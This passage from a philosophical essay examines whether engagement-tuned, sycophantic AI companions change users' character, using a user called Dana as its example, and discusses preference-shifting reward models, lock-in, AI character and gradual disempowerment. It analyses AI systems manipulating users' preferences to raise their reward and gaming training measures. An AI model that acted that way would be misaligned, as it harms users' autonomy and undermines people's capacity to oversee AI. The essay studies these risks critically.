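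Dana's case is closer to Sen's cases, in which people get used to something over many years, than to the fox's. A man with no friends who decides that people are more trouble than they are worth may well be calling the grapes sour. But Dana can still call her friend, and the chatbot has only made every alternative look slow and tiring by comparison.

Elster observed that preferences formed by adaptation tend to reverse when circumstances do, so someone who prefers the city while living there may prefer the country after moving. Preferences formed by learning tend to stay. If Dana's taste for agreeable company disappeared after two months without the chatbot, she had probably adjusted to it rather than learned anything about what makes good company. Zhao and colleagues didn't check for such reversals when they took people's chatbots away. Checking for reversals would miss bad habits that persist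 after their cause has gone.

### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul examines decisions that change the person who makes them. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, because becoming vampires changed their preferences, and would change those of anyone who joined them. Paul thinks some ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are similar. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, or what they will care about afterwards. Paul suggests that people can still choose reasonably by asking whether they want to find out who they would become.

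Dana never gets to ask that. A couple deciding whether to have a child know the choice will change their lives, but Dana is only deciding to ask for help with a message, on Tuesday and again on Thursday. Each decision is small and sensible, and no one ever shows her the woman she will be in ten years and asks whether she wants to go ahead.

Paul's argument is also a problem for Dana's critics, because someone who has never lived closely with an AI may be as badly placed to judge that life as a human is to judge a vampire's. A person does not necessarily see more clearly before the change than after it.

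### How a person came to want something

According to historical accounts of autonomy, whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on how she came to have it. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Parents, teachers and friends influence everyone, so deciding for oneself must be compatible with some influence. Colburn argues that what undermines autonomy is covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it.

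He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of an ice-cream advert during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the advert, some would drop the desire and others would find their own reasons to keep it, but none could sincerely say that they wanted ice cream simply because of the hidden frames.

Much flattery seems to work this way. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people described the sycophantic chatbot as fair or objective. If Dana values her chatbot's agreement because she thinks it is an honest verdict, and would stop valuing it if she learned that the chatbot agrees with nearly everyone, the influence is covert. But she also likes the chatbot because it answers in seconds, which nobody hides from her. Colburn's condition therefore covers flattery but not convenience, which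 may do more to make her dependent. He presents the absence of covert influence as necessary for deciding for oneself, but leaves open whether it is enough.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a broader test in 1991. He asked whether the person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had been paying attention to it. Dana might well have resisted if she had seen her ten years sped up, with her calls to her sister getting rarer and her conversations with the chatbot getting longer. The test applies even when nobody was deceived, but it requires a guess about what she would have done, and people who already disapprove of chatbots will guess that she would have resisted.

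### A model in which the AI changes its own judge

Kleinberg and colleagues modelled a user whose impulsive and reflective selves want different things but never change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that they never change. It starts from a standard model of decision-making, in which a system takes an action in each of a series of states and collects a reward that depends on what happens. Engineers train the system to maximise the total reward.

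In their version, the state of the world includes the state of the person, θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates what happens. Each action can change both θ and the rest of the world. A person in state θ would give step t the rating r(t, θ). Because θ can change during a conversation, the same conversation can have several ratings, and someone has to decide which of them count.

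| Whose preferences count | What the system adds up over n steps |
|---|---|
| The person as she was at the start | r(t, θ₀) for every step |
| The person as she is at each moment | r(t, θₜ) for every step |
| The person as she is at the end | r(t, θₙ) for every step |

Carroll and colleagues test these rules on Bob, who can't stand conspiracy theories. He would rate seeing one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, who would rate each further one at +100. A system that counts Bob's preferences at each moment will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, since three conspiracy theories in a row total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. One that counts only his final preferences will convert him immediately. One that counts his initial preferences will not show him any. But if Bob was already a believer when this last system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him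 again if he recovers.

Companies already train their systems in ways that resemble these rules. Recommender systems that learn from clicks go by what people want at each moment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard chatbot training comes closer to the last rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

They also prove a result for a simple class of cases, in which the system can change a person's preferences once and can't change them back. Suppose her long-run average rating after the change would be higher than the best average the system could reach without it. Then a system that judges each moment by the preferences she has at that moment will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning further ahead does help with clickbait, which pleases people now but loses their trust later. But it also makes slow changes to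 people's tastes worthwhile for the system. A company that replaced clicks per session with satisfaction per year would fix the clickbait problem but might make its system more likely to change what users want.

### An invented example with two partners

Suppose Nadia tries two AI conversation partners, one agreeable and one demanding, and rates each out of 10. People get used to the company they keep, so whichever one she spends a year with, she would come to like it better and have little patience for the other.

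| When Nadia gives the rating | Agreeable partner | Demanding partner |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 7 |
| After a year with the agreeable partner | 8 | 3 |
| After a year with the demanding partner | 3 | 8 |

Her final satisfaction is 8 with either partner, so it can't be used to choose between them. Asking her to compare them at the end doesn't help either, since she will prefer whichever one she has had, by five points. Only her initial preferences distinguish them, and those favour the demanding partner by 7 to 4.

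If Nadia's ratings rise steadily during the year, counting her preferences at each moment also favours the demanding partner, which averages 7.5 over the year against 6 for the agreeable one. If both ratings then stay at 8, the gap narrows, with ten-year averages of 7.95 and 7.8. If her rating of the agreeable partner had settled slightly higher, at 8.5, that partner would have had the higher ten-year average, at about 8.3 to 7.95. Over a long enough period, this rule favours whichever partner is better at making her like it.

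Letting Nadia's initial preferences decide protects her in the original example, but not if the first row is swapped. If she started by rating the agreeable partner 7 and the demanding one 4, with everything else the same, she would get the agreeable partner under this rule. She would never have the demanding year that she would have rated 8 and been glad of. The rule would fail Callard's aspirants in the same way.

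In both versions, one partner's rating climbs from 4 to 8. In the original, that is the agreeable partner, and the woman seems to be losing her taste for honest company, whereas in the other version it is the demanding partner, and she seems to be getting an education. The ratings don't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that people's view of the influence on Bob can reverse if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same.

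### Five other rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all. The other five are attempts to avoid the problems that Bob and Nadia run into.

| Rule for the system | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Count the preferences she would have had without the system. | The system can't help her become better than she would have been anyway. |
| Serve her preferences at each moment, but leave their natural development unchanged. | The system can often do almost nothing. |
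| Consider only the next step. | The system can still find clickbait worthwhile, and it becomes less capable. |
| Count only the preferences that are correct. | Somebody has to decide which those are. |
| Act only if every self she could become prefers the result to having no system. | Often no action qualifies. |

The last rule is the most appealing, because it guarantees that no version of the person is worse off by her own judgment. Suppose that every version of Nadia in the original example would rate having no AI partner at 5. The agreeable partner fails, because she rates it 4 at the start. The demanding partner fails too, because after a year with the agreeable one, she would rate it 3. The rule would leave her with neither, although her initial self would have been happy with the demanding partner.

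Each of the eight rules either permits influence that looks wrong or is too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows a person's preferences and how they will change, which makes the result more troubling, because better data wouldn't remove the problem. They also acknowledge that their model gives people no direct way to say how they want their own preferences to change. The model therefore leaves out much of what Frankfurt and Callard thought important.

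They are still cautiously optimistic. People often help their friends through changes of heart without a theory of whose preferences count, usually in ways both find acceptable.

### Four standards and a hard case for each

If ratings can't separate good influence from bad, reflective endorsement might. This means approving of one's own desire or trait after informed and unpressured thought. Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences similarly separates good ones from bad by the person's own appraisal. This standard respects Dana more than any other, because she remains the judge. But Colburn describes a hard case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to believe she should obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she were free of such disobedient feelings. When she reflects, she sides with obedience, yet her reluctance seems more truly hers than that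 verdict does. Dana could have the same trouble if the chatbot has influenced how she reflects, and more so if she reflects with the chatbot.

Consent in advance avoids this, because the person decides before the influence begins. She might ask for a partner that will make her more patient, and agree to be annoyed by it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It isn't obvious which request it should respect. In a harder case, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one. But he will hate being a poet, and an assistant that still honours his original wish will keep him at it for years. His consent was sincere, but he gave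 it before he could judge what that life would be like.

Freedom to leave looks more robust, and competition between companies is supposed to provide it. Elster thought it could rule out adaptive preferences, since a person who is free not to do something can't want it out of necessity. That test makes Nussbaum's decision to give up opera singing suspect, because she was never free to be a star, yet the decision was healthy. Dana is a hard case in the other direction, because she can delete the app whenever she likes but doesn't want to. Leaving also requires somewhere to go. If her old friend has stopped ringing and her sister has got used to not hearing from her, she can still leave, but she has less to go back to than she did ten years ago.

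Nussbaum's own approach suggests asking whether people keep the capacities that serve many ways of life. She wants governments to secure a list of opportunities and abilities valuable in any plan of life, and to leave people free not to use them. The five capacities that growth depends on, such as owning one's faults and bearing friction with others, are a more modest list of the same kind. By this standard, Dana could spend every evening with her chatbot as long as she could still apologise without it. A hard case would be a composer who gives her whole life to music and at 60 has written two fine symphonies but can't sit through a disagreement. She has lost something useful in most lives, but she knew what she was giving up, and few people would say she had been wronged. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never clearly explains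 what makes a preference adaptive. The title adds a charge of perfectionism, which means building a particular view of the good life into a standard meant for everyone.

The standards fail in different cases, so they are more useful together. The composer has lost a capacity, but she would endorse the loss and chose the life that caused it. Dana, after her ten years, might endorse her habits too. But she never asked for them, she might have resisted if she had seen them forming, and she can no longer do some things she would need to do in almost any other life. When a change fails several standards, an outsider has good grounds for saying that something has gone wrong, but still has no right to take Dana's phone away.

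So no single person is the judge. Dana's present opinion counts, and so does what she wanted before she began. Her sister and her friend know things about her that she doesn't. The company has a great deal of data, but it makes money from one of the answers.

### Does feeling in control settle the matter?

Many chatbots let users change how they behave, which seems a simple way to give users back the choice. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, questioned 169 people in Britain and the United States who had done this, mostly with ChatGPT. Some had written standing instructions and others had built their own characters. Many described a greater sense of autonomy and ownership, and several compared the process to making something. The researchers coded people's reasons and found that 83% had wanted more practical help and 40% had wanted emotional support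 or company.

The most interesting group is the 19% who wanted more pushback. One asked for an AI that would be harsh when tasks were left undone. Another complained that recent models agreed with everything and were "quite resistant to my instructions" to stop. These people noticed that the default flattered them, disliked it and tried to change it, though premise 5 implies they would not. In effect, they consented in advance to a partner that would sometimes annoy them.

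Users who want an AI to push back are probably a small minority. The researchers recruited people who already had experience with such systems, and only about one in five of those who answered the screening question said they had customised one in a lasting way. If a fifth of that group wanted pushback, they would make up about 4% of the people screened. The true share is likely to be higher, because others may ask for criticism in a single message without changing any settings.

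Feeling autonomous doesn't settle the matter, because controlling a chatbot is different from controlling what it does to you. A man who does his own shopping decides which sweets to buy, but he may still eat more of them than he would like. Skjuve and colleagues warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel that they are shaping a system whose important features the company still controls. They didn't measure whether anyone was actually more autonomous. People under covert influence would also still feel autonomous, like Colburn's cinema audience, who feel entirely free as they queue for ice cream.

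Direct evidence that chatbots change what people choose is still limited. Kirk and colleagues found a shift towards AI companionship after a month with a warmer chatbot, as premise 5 predicts, but it was small and may not have lasted. People can also still reject a sycophantic chatbot, as nearly half did when Ibrahim and colleagues let them choose which chatbot to use.

Premise 5 is therefore too strong if it means that users can never correct the harm. But if Dana's chatbot and her taste in company change together over ten years, she has nothing to compare either with. For such slow changes, the premise is plausible but unproven, and her satisfaction is weak evidence that the chatbot has been good for her.

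## Why changes in character could matter for the long-term future

If ten years with a chatbot leave Dana slower to admit a fault, this harms Dana, her sister and her old friend. Premise 6 is the much larger claim that, across very many users, such changes matter for the long-term future. Large numbers alone don't establish this. Back pain in a hundred million people is a great misfortune, but we don't expect it to alter the next century. For the premise to hold, changes in character would have to affect things that outlast the people whose character changed.

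### From individual habits to lasting outcomes

The argument needs four steps.

1. A few widely used products shape many people in similar ways.
2. Those people choose leaders, run institutions and help decide what the next AI systems are like.
3. Companies tune the next systems to the people so shaped.
4. Children grow up with those systems, among those adults, and take both for granted.

Some evidence suggests that many people are getting similar treatment from AI models. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found sycophancy in models from several companies. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) concludes that the documented harm from language models making people more alike outweighs the evidence that they foster variety. But the review covers how people write and reason, and the experiments on character have found mostly small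 effects, measured over weeks at most.

The best evidence that everyday habits can affect who governs comes from Italian television. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached some parts of Italy before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) finds that people who got the channels early were more likely than those who got them later to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and that the difference lasted for five elections. Yet until 1990, according to the American Economic Association, the network had shown overwhelmingly light entertainment, with no educational or political value.

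Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched this entertainment as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. This comes close to supporting premise 6, because an amusing product with no political message seems to have changed people's capacities and then their votes. However, the effect on voting appeared among the elderly as well as the very young, and television can't have shaped the elderly in childhood. Some viewers may instead have grown fond of the channels and then of the man who owned them. An AI company whose owner never runs for office might have no such effect.

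How AI conversation partners will affect the next generation of children is conjecture, because the oldest children born since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are about four. Kirk and colleagues reasonably suggest that today's systems may shape what future generations expect of AI, but they studied only adults.

### A loop between people and the models trained on them

Companies train chatbots on what people write and prefer, which the chatbots in turn influence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study whether this loop could lead to lock-in, where one set of ideas becomes so dominant and persistent that the alternatives shrink or disappear.

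In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect measurements. They also consult an AI, which forms its view by pooling theirs. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own opinion. She therefore counts her opinion twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

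Let N be the number of participants, counting the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The outcome depends on

(N−1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is more than 1, the loop amplifies errors faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross that threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But the model leaves out much that would help, such as people talking to each other and checking facts. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

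The researchers looked for signs of the loop in about 840,000 conversations from a site where people used OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. At each of the three model updates they could test, the trend in variety turned downward. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, variety fell after updates on all six of their measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. The study also measured what people typed, which can change because they have found new uses for a chatbot.

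A similar loop could affect taste. If people who are used to agreement rate agreeable replies higher, and a company trains on those ratings, its next chatbot will be more agreeable and its users will get even more used to agreement. The evidence is mixed. Kirk and colleagues found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

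A feedback loop could also keep people from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant serves the preferences it has already inferred, and so may keep its user attached to values she would otherwise have outgrown. If Dana once told her chatbot that she has no patience for unreliable people, it may keep reinforcing that impatience. Across a society, this could make people slower to reject practices that earlier generations accepted.

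### The character of AI systems

Most writers who connect AI with the long-term future worry about the AI's character more than the user's. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define AI character as the stable dispositions, such as honesty or obedience, that shape how an AI acts in ethically significant situations. They expect AI systems to advise presidents and chief executives, draft laws and run whole organisations. Small differences in character could then have enormous effects, through rare, high-stakes decisions or through hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations.

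In one of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country and asks her AI chief of staff for a plan. A sycophantic AI praises her courage and starts work, while a better one tells her the idea has serious problems and asks her to think again. MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI character affects how well such situations go even if engineers learn to make AI systems do what their makers intend. They think it also affects how likely AI systems are to seize power, and how bad the result would be if they did.

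The argument matters for Dana because of what MacAskill and Davidson write about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones. The public doesn't yet have firm expectations of AI. People used to systems with ethical commitments might be horrified by one that helps with something shabby, while people used to pure obedience might resent any refusal. Either expectation could persist, because companies would build AI to meet it. Relationships with AI systems add to this path dependence. MacAskill and Davidson expect people to have AI advisers, therapists, friends and mentors, which will shape their ethical views and even their views on how to reflect. Each person will also be influenced "by other humans who have been shaped by their AIs".

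If MacAskill and Davidson are right, Dana's chatbot could affect people who never use it, through the advice she gives her trainee and what she puts up with from her colleagues. But they present their claim as a forecast, in a few sentences and without data. The closest evidence is the small and perhaps temporary shift towards AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found.

### Will competition wash the choice out?

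MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that nobody will have much choice about AI character. Competition for profit, satisfied users, public approval and military power may push every company towards much the same character, perhaps a sycophantic one, or towards letting users choose the character they want. Users' instructions will also limit how much an AI's own dispositions matter, since a determined user can ignore the AI's protests or tell it to behave differently.

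Engagement tuning is one of these competitive pressures. A company that selects the version people return to most lets the market determine its chatbot's character. So MacAskill and Davidson's four replies to the objection also need to apply to engagement tuning, and some apply better than others.

They reply that the constraints are loose. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably, and a handful of leading companies, or a single one far ahead, would have room to choose how their AIs behave. Users also often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only a vague idea of how to think it through, and would be content with many kinds of answer. Similarly, when Dana asks for help with a quarrel in the evening, she would probably accept a reply that began with her friend's side of it.

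They also expect some changes to bring large benefits with only small drawbacks. A user might find an AI's encouragement to reflect on her values mildly annoying without switching to another product. This reply is strongest for rare events such as a constitutional crisis, where companies can't use the market to test how an AI behaves. It is weaker for personal conversations, which companies can test every day. If an AI asks users about a friend's point of view and this makes one in 200 skip the next day, hardly anyone has switched products, but a test on several hundred thousand users will detect the loss. A company that always keeps the version with higher retention will drop the question.

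Their third reply is path dependence. If early choices persist, a company that makes its chatbot challenge people now may teach them to expect to be challenged, while one that flatters them may teach them not to expect it.

Their remaining reply is that governments will eventually make demands about how powerful AI behaves, so it would be better to work out acceptable rules early. This advice is sensible for AI systems in armies but less useful in Dana's case, because few officials have any view on how a chatbot should console an adult after a quarrel.

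The objection also affects premise 6, because if human instructions determine what AI systems achieve, the character of the people giving them matters a great deal.

### How a culture might lose its hold without anyone noticing

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. As AI replaces human work and thought, people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture a little at a time. (Douglas and Duvenaud, who took part in the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, are among the authors.)

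Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* explains the cultural part with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856, a young woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief then died out because it had ruined the community that held it. Kulveit argues that because ideas needed human minds to spread, there has always been a limit on how much a lasting idea could harm the people who held it. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems would not have this limit.

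His argument resembles premise 5, since voting and wealth protect people only if they still want what is good for them. He writes that if the Xhosa had held a vote, they would have voted to kill the cattle. He expects disempowerment to "feel fine", because people will have a culture that explains why it is good.

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) applies this to conversation. He thinks the most profound cultural change comes when people develop, contest and refine their values with AI systems instead of with each other. People notice when they lose a job, but a change in their values feels like a change of mind. But Sahoo is too confident about the precedents. He treats it as established that social media algorithms have radicalised politics, whereas Qiu and colleagues note that studies of echo chambers conflict and systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

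The capacities that personal growth depends on could also affect whether people keep control of AI systems. Suppose a city council hands planning decisions to an AI system, a few more each year. Every step saves money, and nobody can point to a decision that went badly. Someone on the council still needs to ask who could overrule the system if it were wrong, work through a long technical answer, and ask again when colleagues are tired of the question. Doing so takes independent judgment, sustained effort and a tolerance for friction. If ten years of conversation with agreeable AI partners had weakened those capacities in most of the council, the handover might go through unchallenged.

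*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) raises the possibility that habitual users become less able or willing to tolerate ambiguity, disagreement and delayed reassurance, all of which are common in democratic politics. Nobody has tested whether heavy chatbot users make worse jurors or councillors. The paper also cites evidence that AI companions can improve long-term wellbeing in people who already have a moderate social network.

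The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises another objection, that Kulveit and colleagues assume, without showing it, that the decline would start from societies that mostly produce what people want. If existing culture often serves people badly, an AI that helped them question it might be an improvement. Readers of Kulveit's essay complained that such scenarios stay abstract. In reply, he listed people handing resources to AI systems they regard as humanity's rightful heirs, and people plugging themselves into machines that give constant pleasure. These examples are concrete, but very different from Dana's messages.

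### Everyone alike, or everyone apart

People often confuse two fears about a society of chatbot users. The first is that everybody becomes alike. Knox and colleagues quote a journalist who let ChatGPT make her decisions for a week, found that it steered her towards common options, and feared that such systems "flatten us out". The second is that each person withdraws into a relationship with a chatbot tailored to them. Knox and colleagues suggest that an agreeable companion may reinforce whatever its user brings to it, until her beliefs and tastes no longer fit with anyone else's. They doubt that the two influences would simply cancel out.

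People could become more alike in manner while their beliefs grow further apart. Suppose Dana and her friend quarrel, and each turns to a chatbot that consoles them in the same soothing style. They might start to handle quarrels in similar ways, while each comes to believe that the other is at fault.

If people become more alike, their society has fewer ways of living to learn from and less pressure to change its norms. Knox and colleagues fear that its values could stop changing. If people instead withdraw from those who disagree with them, plenty of variety remains, but it becomes harder for people to decide anything together. In an example from MacAskill and Davidson, a church gives its members an AI instructed to maintain their faith. One version reinforces their views and helps them cut off friends who disagree. Another helps them live by their religion but keeps presenting other views.

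Making people less uniform can reduce their common ground, and protecting common ground can make them more uniform. Personalising chatbots would make users less alike, but as Qiu and colleagues point out, it only shrinks the echo chamber to one person. Training every chatbot to give the same balanced answers would protect common ground but somewhat reduce variety. A chatbot that sent Dana back to her friend would help with both problems, because her friend differs from Dana and from the average person.

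### Worse lives and worse decisions

Changes in character could make people's lives worse, or make people worse at steering the future. If chatbots made 500 million people's lives 1% less good than they would otherwise have been, the total loss would equal that of five million entire lives. That would be a catastrophe by ordinary standards, though hardly anyone would notice the loss in their own life. But if companies changed course in 2060, children born after that would escape most of the harm.

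Damage to people's ability to steer is harder to estimate, and it might last much longer. If voters and leaders in 2040 gave away powers that nobody could take back, people in 2060 couldn't undo that even if they had better judgement. Premise 6 depends mainly on this kind of harm, so it also requires that people will soon make choices that are very hard to reverse, and that slightly worse character would make those choices noticeably worse. The first claim is plausible if AI becomes as powerful as MacAskill and Davidson expect. There is almost no direct evidence for the second beyond the Italian study.

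One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that losing one's resources to a bad AI-made ideology is only one point on a scale, because people who keep their money and votes may still use them poorly. In the reader's illustration, the difference between using them poorly and using them better mattered 99 times as much as whether an ideology had captured them. This is a good reason not to treat cultural capture as uniquely terrible, but it strengthens the case for caring about growth, because using money and votes well takes the kind of judgement premise 6 is about.

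### Have people always worried like this?

In 1941, an American paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio. People had already worried about novels, and later worried about comics, television and social media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* describes how such alarms attract research money and political attention, then give way to the next one before researchers have settled anything. Most of the alarms now look foolish, so anyone who predicts that chatbots will ruin human character should start with low confidence.

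Earlier media may still have affected character, though. If Durante and colleagues are right, light entertainment changed Italian politics for many years, and economists took decades to show it. Some past alarms may have been right about changes too slow for the research of the time to detect. Chatbots also differ from novels in relevant ways. A novel is the same for every reader and doesn't reply, and nobody rewrites it each month to increase the share of readers who return.

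People who grew up with novels and television are poor judges of what those media did to them, as a critic could point out. But this would be true whether the media had harmed them or done them good, so it can't support either side. Long-term studies that begin while many people still don't use chatbots would be more useful.

Companies, lawmakers and users also adapt. Knox and colleagues describe how still-unresolved lawsuits over teenagers' deaths pushed companies to act in 2025. Character.ai announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, and OpenAI planned parental controls. California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to remind users that they're not talking to a human, and requires companies to have procedures for preventing talk of suicide. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users adapted to the colder chatbots.

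These responses came quickly because the harm was visible and terrible. A gradual loss of patience doesn't kill anyone or prompt anyone to sue, and American courts give little help to people with purely emotional injuries. But norms can form without a lawsuit. Families could come to think it rude to settle a quarrel through a chatbot, as many already think it rude to use a phone at dinner. That depends partly on whether enough people keep settling quarrels without chatbots for long enough to compare the two.

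### If AI progress is fast

Dana's character changes over ten years, and AI may change the world sooner than that. Anyone who leads a government in the early 2030s will have grown up without chatbots. If those leaders settle the most important questions about AI, a slow decline in the public's character will come too late to affect their decisions much.

Even if AI progress is fast, a related worry remains. A head of state with an invasion plan could do harm after hearing from one sycophantic AI adviser at a critical moment, even without ten years of flattery. This is an argument against sycophantic AI, but it doesn't depend on the claim that AI changes character.

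AI systems might also come to make so many decisions that human character hardly matters. MacAskill and Davidson's imagined critic thinks people would still set the direction, as the head of a large company does without reading every email. Human character would then still matter, but mostly that of a few powerful people. If people no longer set the direction, premise 6 fails, and the world has a bigger problem than changes in human character.

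Premise 6 is therefore most plausible if AI quickly becomes central to people's lives but humans keep making most decisions for a few decades. Accounts of gradual disempowerment rely on similar timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power.

### Larger risks

Engineered pandemics, war between great powers, AI-assisted coups and AI systems seizing power could each do permanent damage through far fewer steps than changes in character would. Someone choosing how to spend a career or a fortune to help the distant future should probably put these risks ahead of the effects of AI conversation partners on character. Premise 6 has less evidence behind it than any of the other five, and delaying biosecurity work to study those effects would be a mistake.

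But companies don't face that choice when they decide how a chatbot should treat its users, and giving it a better manner may reduce retention only slightly. Better character might also help with the larger risks, since preventing a war or a coup can depend on one adviser being willing to tell a powerful person he is wrong.

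## Tuning conversation partners for growth instead

Suppose the company behind Dana's chatbot wants her to grow, and accepts that people may use the chatbot less as a result. Its engineers still need a measure for training the chatbot and choosing between versions. Return visits are appealing largely because they are easy to count and the figures arrive within days.

Four replacements for engagement as a training target look feasible: ratings that users give weeks later, goals that users set for themselves, tests of what users can do without the chatbot, and written principles for how the model should behave. Training could raise a chatbot's score on any of the four without helping anyone.

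### Four targets and how they could go wrong

Dana presses thumbs-up on a draft message before she sends it. The company could ask her to rate it again three weeks later, when she knows whether her friend replied. Engineers could then train the reward model on these later ratings.

Dana's later rating of a conversation depends far more on her friend and her own memory than on any one reply, so later ratings are noisy. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/d² people in each group to detect a difference of d standard deviations between two versions. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and detecting a twentieth of a standard deviation takes about 6,400. A large company can easily find that many, so later ratings are practical for choosing between versions, though poor for judging single replies.

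A chatbot could earn good later ratings by giving timid advice that nobody regrets, or by persuading Dana that whatever happened was for the best. People who quit in annoyance wouldn't answer the survey. Carroll and colleagues also showed that a system that plans further ahead has a stronger incentive to change what people want.

Goals are more personal. Dana might tell the chatbot that she wants to stop sending messages she regrets, and the company could check her progress each month. This lets her decide what counts as improvement. But a chatbot scored on whether users reach their goals will do best by steering them towards easy ones. Dana could also reach her goal by no longer writing to her friend at all. Callard's aspirants would struggle even to set a goal, because they don't yet understand what they are trying to value.

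The most direct measure of growth is what Dana can do without the chatbot. A company could pay a few thousand volunteers to use one of two versions for six months and then stop for two weeks. In those two weeks, they would write a difficult message unaided and talk through a hard decision, and friends who had agreed to take part would report how any quarrels went. Trials of AI tutors already do something similar with exams.

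Training on such tests would encourage teaching to the test. Dana might learn to write a fine apology for the researchers and still never send one to her friend, because being able to do something doesn't make her inclined to do it. A chatbot could also raise her score by refusing help she reasonably wants, such as finding the budget line she entered twice. And the results would take six months, by which time the company might have replaced both versions.

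Written principles are the quickest method to apply. Engineers write down how the model should treat people, and a second model grades replies against the text. However, it grades only the wording of each reply, not the effect on the user. A chatbot trained on these grades might learn to end every reply by suggesting that users talk to a friend, and they would soon stop reading that line.

A sensible company would probably train on principles and use the slower measures only to decide which version to release. A measure kept out of training is harder to game, because individual replies aren't optimized for it. Repeatedly choosing the version that scores best would still exploit the measure's weaknesses, but more slowly.

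### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish principles of this kind. Anthropic released its current document in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the document replaced a 2023 list of principles drawn from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says Claude should not flatter people, or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their interest. Any appeal Claude has should be like that of a good friend who wants the user to do well. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to someone who only wants a piece of code. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while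 showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

The constitution also warns against paternalism and moralising, and treats supporting a person's growth as one sign of real care. This is close to the standard critics of engagement tuning want. But it has the same weakness as reflective endorsement, since the chatbot may by now have shaped much of Dana's reflection.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which aims to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the model. Two months later, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, reasoning that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

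OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is reasonable, because an hour spent learning calculus is time well spent. But it leaves OpenAI to decide which hours are beneficial, and that is hard for anyone to judge in cases like Dana's evenings.

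The companies also differ over what the model should care about. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to come from care for the user, and prefers cultivating judgement to imposing rules. OpenAI wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions, and says benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for the models to pursue on their own. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify. If Claude handles Dana's quarrel badly, an outsider may find it hard to show which sentence of the constitution it failed to follow.

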